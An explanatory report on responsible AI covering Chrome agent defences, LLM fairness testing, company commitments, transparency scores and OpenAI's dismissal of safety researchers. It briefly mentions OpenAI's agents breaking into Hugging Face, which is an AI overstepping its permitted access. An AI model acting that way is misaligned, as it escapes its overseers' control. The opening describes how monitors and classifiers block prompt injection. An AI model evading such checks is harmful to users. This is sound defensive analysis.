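Google relies little on the model alone to protect the agent in its Chrome browser from such attacks. A classifier checks each page for hidden instructions. A separate model reviews the agent's proposed actions and can block any that don't fit the user's request. Other limits restrict the agent to data related to the task, and a person must confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords. Google also tests the agent with automated attacks, using language models to vary examples written by security researchers.

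A useful test of these defences measures both how often attacks succeed and how often the agent still finishes legitimate tasks, because an agent could block every attack by refusing to open any web page, which would make it useless. Asking the user to confirm every click would also stop many attacks, but people who confirm hundreds of actions a day soon stop reading the requests. Google's progress report gives neither figure for Gemini 3.

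### Fairness in general-purpose models

The fairness measures for a loan model assume a known group of applicants, one decision and one outcome. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that a general-purpose language model has none of these, and that nobody can make such a model fair in every use. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor often needs to know it, so engineers can't just remove it from the model. Leaving such personal details out of the training data would not work either, because a person's writing reveals many of them.

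The groups that a fairness test should compare depend on the country and the task, and two components that are each fair can form an unfair system when combined. In February 2024, Google's Gemini depicted soldiers and politicians as racially diverse in periods when nearly all of them were white men. The same variety would have suited a picture of a modern office, but it was wrong for those periods, and outsiders could not tell how the system had produced the images.

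Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is conceptual, and they don't conclude that testing is pointless. When an employer uses a language model to accept or reject CVs, the test again has a group of applicants and a decision, so a tester can calculate selection rates. If the employer later learns how well people did the job, it can calculate error rates for those it hired. The impossibility result then applies too. The measures therefore apply to a particular use of a model but not to the model as a whole.

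Most recent tests of this kind change the name on an application and leave everything else the same. For *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage from four models, using names that suggested Black, Hispanic or white men and women. They found a consistent effect only in hiring. It was small, and applications with names suggesting white men scored lowest, the opposite of what most audits have found. Names also hint at social class, so the effect may not reflect race or sex alone. Three of the four models came from one company, and Morla and colleagues do not claim that the result applies to language models in general.

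Morla and colleagues' more lasting contribution may be a correction to their own method. Language models often give different scores when asked the same thing twice, so testers compare the gap between groups with this random variation. Morla and colleagues had first compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two runs. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are, so even with no bias, the gap looks about 2.25 times as large as the random variation. An earlier draft of their paper had reported a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial discrimination.

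Comparing group averages does not reveal when a model treats an individual unfairly. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested Indian names on otherwise identical CVs and found no significant link between the type of surname and the scores. Yet the DeepSeek model gave a surgeon called Rahul Tiwari 70 out of 100 and the same surgeon 30 when the surname was Damor, which suggests membership of a historically disadvantaged caste or tribe. This pair is good evidence that a model can be fair on average and still treat one applicant very badly, though it is poor evidence of a general bias because the researchers picked it out after the main analysis.

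*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) compared JEV, a model designed for making decisions, with leading language models on 572 English CVs. JEV predicted about as well as the language models, gave more consistent answers, and cost as little as one sixty-seventh as much. The paper warns that its results "do not certify any model as fair for hiring", because the tests used altered CVs and left out characteristics such as disability and religion. It recommends that employers audit models on their own applicants and repeat the audit whenever the model changes. This leaves much of the work of measuring fairness to the companies that buy general-purpose models, although they usually know less about the models than the developers do.

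### Who decides when measures conflict

None of these measures determines whether a bank should give priority to protecting reliable borrowers from mistaken refusals or to making a flag mean the same thing in every group. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to recommend how to settle such conflicts, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

The choice of measure depends partly on how a prediction is used. False positives do the most direct harm when a flag leads to a penalty, such as detention or a refused loan, while false negatives matter more when it leads to help. Bell and colleagues give the example of a school that uses a model to choose pupils for extra tutoring, where the worst mistake is to pass over a child who needs it. They also recommend that developers talk to the people a system affects before choosing a measure, but those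 people may disagree. A borrower whom the model wrongly refused and a saver whose deposits fund the loans have different interests, and both have a reasonable claim on the bank.

Someone therefore has to choose, and accountability should include a record of who chose and why. For the loan model, the record might show that the head of lending preferred equal predictive value, knew that this meant false positive rates of 0.20 and 0.05, consulted borrowers from both groups, and agreed to review the decision after a year. If the bank had trained the model privately, the record would also give the value of ε and the accuracy each group lost as a result. A regulator or a refused applicant could then challenge that choice, which they can't do if the bank says only that it takes fairness and privacy seriously.

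Microsoft's Standard and NIST's framework already call for parts of this record, though both let the organisation set the limits. A written reason can still be self-serving. A team that tries every measure in IBM's fairness toolkit will probably find one on which its model looks fair, so the record should also include the measures the team calculated and rejected.

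## Whether published principles change what companies build

Principles can change a company's procedures, then its products, and then how those products affect people, but each step can fail. A bank might require a fairness test before it launches a loan model, change the model because of the results, and then refuse fewer reliable borrowers. But it might also carefully record how it chose a measure of fairness and then ignore the result. Companies mostly publish evidence about procedures, while their critics care more about harm, so the two sides often disagree even though their claims are compatible.

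### The case that principles do not bind

In 2019 Brent Mittelstadt, the Oxford philosopher who questioned the apparent consensus on AI principles, compared AI developers with doctors, who also work under broad ethical principles. In de Laat's summary of the argument, AI developers lack medicine's common values, norms of good practice, practical methods and mechanisms of accountability. A doctor who breaches a duty to a patient can lose the licence to practise, whereas an engineer who builds a discriminatory loan model owes the bank's applicants no comparable professional duty and doesn't hold a licence that could be revoked.

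Other critics argue that principles do harm by delaying law. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at MIT's Media Lab, wrote in The Intercept in 2019 that technology companies had promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal limits on their products. Ochigame distinguished voluntary principles, mild regulation that calls for technical adjustments, and strict regulation that restricts or bans some uses, and wrote that companies tended to support the first two and oppose the third. For example, the police can keep using facial recognition while engineers work on making it equally accurate for everyone.

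The legal scholar Elettra Bietti criticised both ethics washing and "ethics bashing", the habit of dismissing all moral argument about technology because companies misuse it. In *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022), Luke Munn argued that the principles are too contested to guide anyone, that the industry and its training mostly ignore them, and that nothing happens to a company that breaks them.

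The claim that company principles delayed legislation is hard to test, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done without them. The timing gives it mixed support, stronger for the United States than for Europe. Percy and colleagues, most of whom worked for the gambling software company Playtech, compared AI with data protection. The OECD issued data protection principles in 1980, and the EU adopted a directive 15 years later. The OECD issued its AI principles in 2019, and the EU proposed its AI law in April 2021. Percy and colleagues estimate that the EU moved from general discussion to a legal proposal about twice as fast for AI. However, many of the AI law's rules for high-risk systems are still not in force. The US Congress has passed no general AI law in the ten years since the Partnership on AI began.

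### What a text can do without a penalty

Defenders reply that principles can be useful even if nobody enforces them. An engineer who objects to a launch can cite a public promise, which is easier than arguing from personal conviction. A manager can use the same promise to ask for a budget or a review board, and legislators can borrow the wording.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Many practitioners in the United States and Britain said they had realised responsible AI mattered when their employer introduced a policy on it. Practitioners in Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and other European countries more often traced their awareness to the EU's data protection law. Deng and colleagues also found four surveys that asked practitioners to rank the principles. Practitioners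 ranked privacy first in all four, and it was also the principle backed by the most law.

Law can evidently serve the same purpose as company principles, at least in making employees aware of a problem. Principles are therefore most useful where no law covers the subject, but that is also where a company can withdraw them most easily. Google's employees could not cite the company's ban on weapons work against its 2026 Pentagon contract, because Google had deleted the ban in 2025.

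### Procedures: what practitioners report

The review, published in August 2026, is the broadest evidence on whether companies have changed how they work. All nine authors had written studies that qualified for inclusion, and five are at Microsoft Research. They were therefore partly reviewing their own work and, for those five, their employer's industry, but they still report a great deal of failure.

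Before about 2022, developers who tested for bias usually did so because a colleague pushed for it or the public had already found a problem. In one study, practitioners said they were told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for bias. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe regular fairness tests, specialist jobs and oversight boards with members from several departments. Some employees now have performance targets for documentation. Developers also report using the free toolkits that IBM, Microsoft and Google released, which is some evidence of uptake that de Laat's web search in 2021 could not provide.

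Few of the studies followed the same people over time. In one that did, Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Most of the other evidence of progress compares different people at different companies, so some of the apparent change may come from who the researchers recruited.

The obstacles have changed much less.

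- *Knowledge*: more than 120 of the 161 studies found that practitioners, even those assigned to responsible AI, often lacked the necessary expertise or training.
- *Priority*: more than 120 reported that companies put other AI development first. Practitioners described deadlines that left time only for superficial tests of bias.
- *Fit*: more than 100 found the available rules and tools too general for the product or the stage of work.

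These obstacles can make a seemingly sound procedure ineffective. In a 2023 study by Agathe Balayn, one of the reviewers, and her colleagues, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair. A manager who saw only the completed fairness report would not know this. In finance, recruitment and healthcare, where older laws already applied, organisations often formally required fairness testing but seldom assigned anyone with the skill to do it.

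Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company satisfies a rule by setting up committees and forms but doesn't change its conduct. They cite Lauren Edelman's research on US employers, who responded to laws against discrimination by creating personnel procedures. Courts accepted these procedures as evidence of diligence even where little else had changed. The Texas law that gives companies a defence for following NIST's guidance could have a similar effect on AI.

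The methods of the 161 studies limit what they can show. Researchers used interviews in 106 studies (with 27 participants on average), surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. They observed people at work in only three and ran controlled experiments in only two. Interviews can show that a company has a fairness test and that its staff value it, but rarely how the model would have turned out without it. People who agree to discuss responsible AI with a researcher may also care about it more than their colleagues do. Only nine studies included participants from Asia, and most studies concerned older predictive systems, so they reveal little about the companies that build today's largest models.

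Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI, includes similar evidence from a survey of businesses run with the consultancy McKinsey. The share of businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025, and the number of specialist governance roles grew by 17%. But the average company scored only 2.3 on a four-level scale of maturity, up from 2.0, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. At level 2, a company is still integrating responsible AI practices into its work, and at level 3, all the necessary ones are in place. The main obstacles were lack of knowledge (59%), budgets (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%). Because businesses reported on themselves and McKinsey advises clients on responsible AI, the survey is better evidence of what managers say than of what their products do.

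### Promises to the White House, scored

Outside researchers have also checked whether companies kept their promises. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about the safety, security and trustworthiness of their most advanced models. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 narrower promises and gives a company a point for each one that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, show it kept. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

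The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The table gives the results for some of the 30 promises.

| Promise | Companies credited, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which it is unsuitable | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 |
| Test for all the risks listed in the commitments | 2 |
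| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described what its model could do, which also helps sell the model. Companies scored lowest on preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They averaged 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

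A low score does not prove that a company broke its word. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some signatories barely develop their own models and had few weights to protect. Vague wording also made some points easy to earn, and a company can take a real step towards keeping a promise while another part of it does the opposite. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations. Less than eight months after the scoring period ended, Reuters reported on the Meta rules that had allowed "romantic or sensual" chatbot conversations with children.

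Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the commitments, so they could not tell how much the commitments had changed the companies. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's way of doing business already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence and require a public report, for example after six months.

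### The transparency index

Transparency is a good principle to test because outsiders can see whether a company has published information. Two of the researchers who scored the White House commitments, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Its team scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 items, such as where training data came from, how much computing power training used and how many people use the model.

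In the third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

The average fell sharply in 2025, but the three averages are not strictly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the items and made several of them harder. It also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for nearly half of the fall.

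Even so, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Only 30% of the companies that the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI fell from the two most transparent to the two least transparent by 2025. Much of the 2024 rise came from companies publishing new information in reports that the team had asked them to write. The team's regular requests apparently led companies to disclose more for a year, then became somewhat less effective.

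A company's principles are a poor guide to its transparency score. IBM and Meta both list transparency among their pillars, but IBM scored 95, the highest result in the index's history, while Meta lost 29 points in a year and finished in the bottom half. The type of customer a company serves may explain more. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which can insist on documentation before they sign a contract. People who use a free chatbot don't have that leverage. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces alone to improve transparency much on several subjects, including training data.

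A company can also publish information about a product without improving it. It could disclose that its speech software makes twice as many errors for Black speakers, earn credit for transparency and leave the software unchanged. Buyers and regulators would at least know about the problem.

### From a document to a product

Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether a code of ethics changes developers' decisions in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical dilemmas, and told some of them to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, the computer scientists' association, when they answered. The researchers found no effect on these participants' decisions compared with the control group's.

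The experiment used imaginary cases, and its 168 participants were too few to rule out a small effect. More importantly, an instruction in a questionnaire is much weaker than a rule that reviewers enforce. At Microsoft, a team cannot start development until reviewers have approved its impact assessment, whatever its members think of the company's principles. The result is therefore strong evidence against the effectiveness of a page of values on a website, but weaker evidence against a framework that requires review.

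Responsible AI frameworks can change what companies sell. Microsoft stopped offering emotion inference from faces when it introduced the second version of its Standard. Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest after an ethics review, but officially cited a lack of resources. Google cannot have withdrawn to look good, since it hid the ethics review's role in the decision. Both examples are serious evidence against the view that the frameworks are only ethics washing.

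But outsiders don't know how typical such decisions are, because neither Microsoft nor Google publishes how many of its reviews led to a change. De Laat found that seven of the 24 companies in the 2021 survey had published nothing about putting their principles into effect.

Research done inside a company can also change a model, at least in the laboratory. Percy and colleagues examined software that Playtech used to identify people at risk of harm from gambling, and found that one model was biased in favour of women. Their method cut the gap between the sexes in the true positive rate (the share of at-risk people the model correctly identifies) by 44%, but reduced overall accuracy. A fairness principle should produce results like this, with a measured gap and a reported loss of accuracy. However, the work was done by the company's own researchers and covers only one model.

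The evidence that principles matter is weaker when companies are compared with each other. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii all reduced their errors on darker-skinned women between the two MIT audits of facial analysis, and all three had faced public criticism. Microsoft and IBM had published AI principles by the time of the second audit. Megvii published none until 2019, yet it improved far more than IBM. Three companies are too few for a general conclusion, but principles were clearly not necessary for a large improvement.

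Meta's advertising allows a comparison within one company. Its fairness pillar covered all its products, but when Imana and colleagues tested one ad under different labels, Meta's system for balancing audiences worked well only with the housing label, the only one with legal targets. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, so its principles may have had some effect there too. It also kept meeting the housing targets after it dissolved its responsible AI team, which suggests that a company can keep meeting an enforceable numerical target without the people who first argued for it.

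### When employees object

Employees can cite published principles, but managers decide how to respond. Schiff and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem, in which engineers feel responsible for the quality of their product but expect lawyers or managers to deal with its wider effects, while ethicists hired to deal with those effects may have no real say. Deng and colleagues report that responsible AI teams are often understaffed and that many of their jobs are insecure.

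In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. There are two conflicting accounts of the case. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

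The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had worked with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly about safety.

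Outsiders cannot tell from this evidence which account is right. A company investigating a hacking incident has good reason to control who sees the details, and employees can break a legitimate rule with good intentions. But OpenAI did not publicly specify what the researchers had shared or which rule they had broken. It wrote the policy, ran the investigation and imposed the penalty itself, much as Google alone decided whether Timnit Gebru's paper could appear. If employees believe that a misjudged conversation with an outside evaluator could end their careers, evaluators will learn less, even if OpenAI was justified in this case.

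OpenAI had made promises on both subjects. It scored highest on the 2023 White House commitments but got no credit for five of them, including "empower trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues gave credit for that promise only to Google and the start-up Inflection, which had made safety assessments part of their launch preparations and authorised their teams to block malicious users. On 29 September 2026, ten days before it publicly defended the dismissals, OpenAI also signed the White House agreement that calls for a safety team with enough authority and for independent evaluators.

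Employees have more power when they can take a concern outside the company. Two studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues propose whistleblower channels for cases where internal channels fail, though it remains unclear who would run or pay for them. California's law now protects some whistleblowers at frontier developers, and an employer cannot remove that protection by revising its principles.

### Whether harm has fallen

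Evidence on harm is the scarcest. Stanford HAI concludes that there are no standardised data for tracking progress on fairness, privacy and explainability over time.

The nearest substitute for a direct measure is a count of reported incidents. The AI Incident Database, whose editors review reports of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The annual figure was below 100 in every year before 2022. An OECD monitor, which automatically collects news reports in several languages, counted 435 in January 2026 alone. The difference between the two shows how much the totals depend on how incidents are counted.

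Rising incident totals do not prove that responsible AI has failed, because far more people now use AI. If the number of users had doubled between 2024 and 2025 while incidents rose by 55%, incidents per user would have fallen by more than a fifth. Reporters may also have become more interested in AI's mistakes. The database has poor coverage of the harms that fairness principles address. Someone wrongly refused a loan usually doesn't know that a model made the mistake, so no newspaper writes about it. The database also misses incidents because it relies on English-language media.

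Businesses' own reports conflict on whether responsible AI policies reduce incidents. The share that credited their policies with doing so rose by eight percentage points in the survey by the AI Index and McKinsey, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But AI News reports from the same survey that the share of organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, and that the share rating their response to incidents as "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%. Companies with better monitoring might have noticed more incidents and judged themselves more strictly, or companies might have released AI products faster than their staff could supervise them. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, because the survey did not compare similar companies with and without policies or check their answers against independent records.

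Even a measured improvement in a product may not help the people it was meant for. Meta's system narrowed the racial gap in who saw an ad, but sometimes both Black and white users saw less of the ad as a result. Imana and colleagues could not test whether the system helped anyone find a home, because their ads were not for housing.
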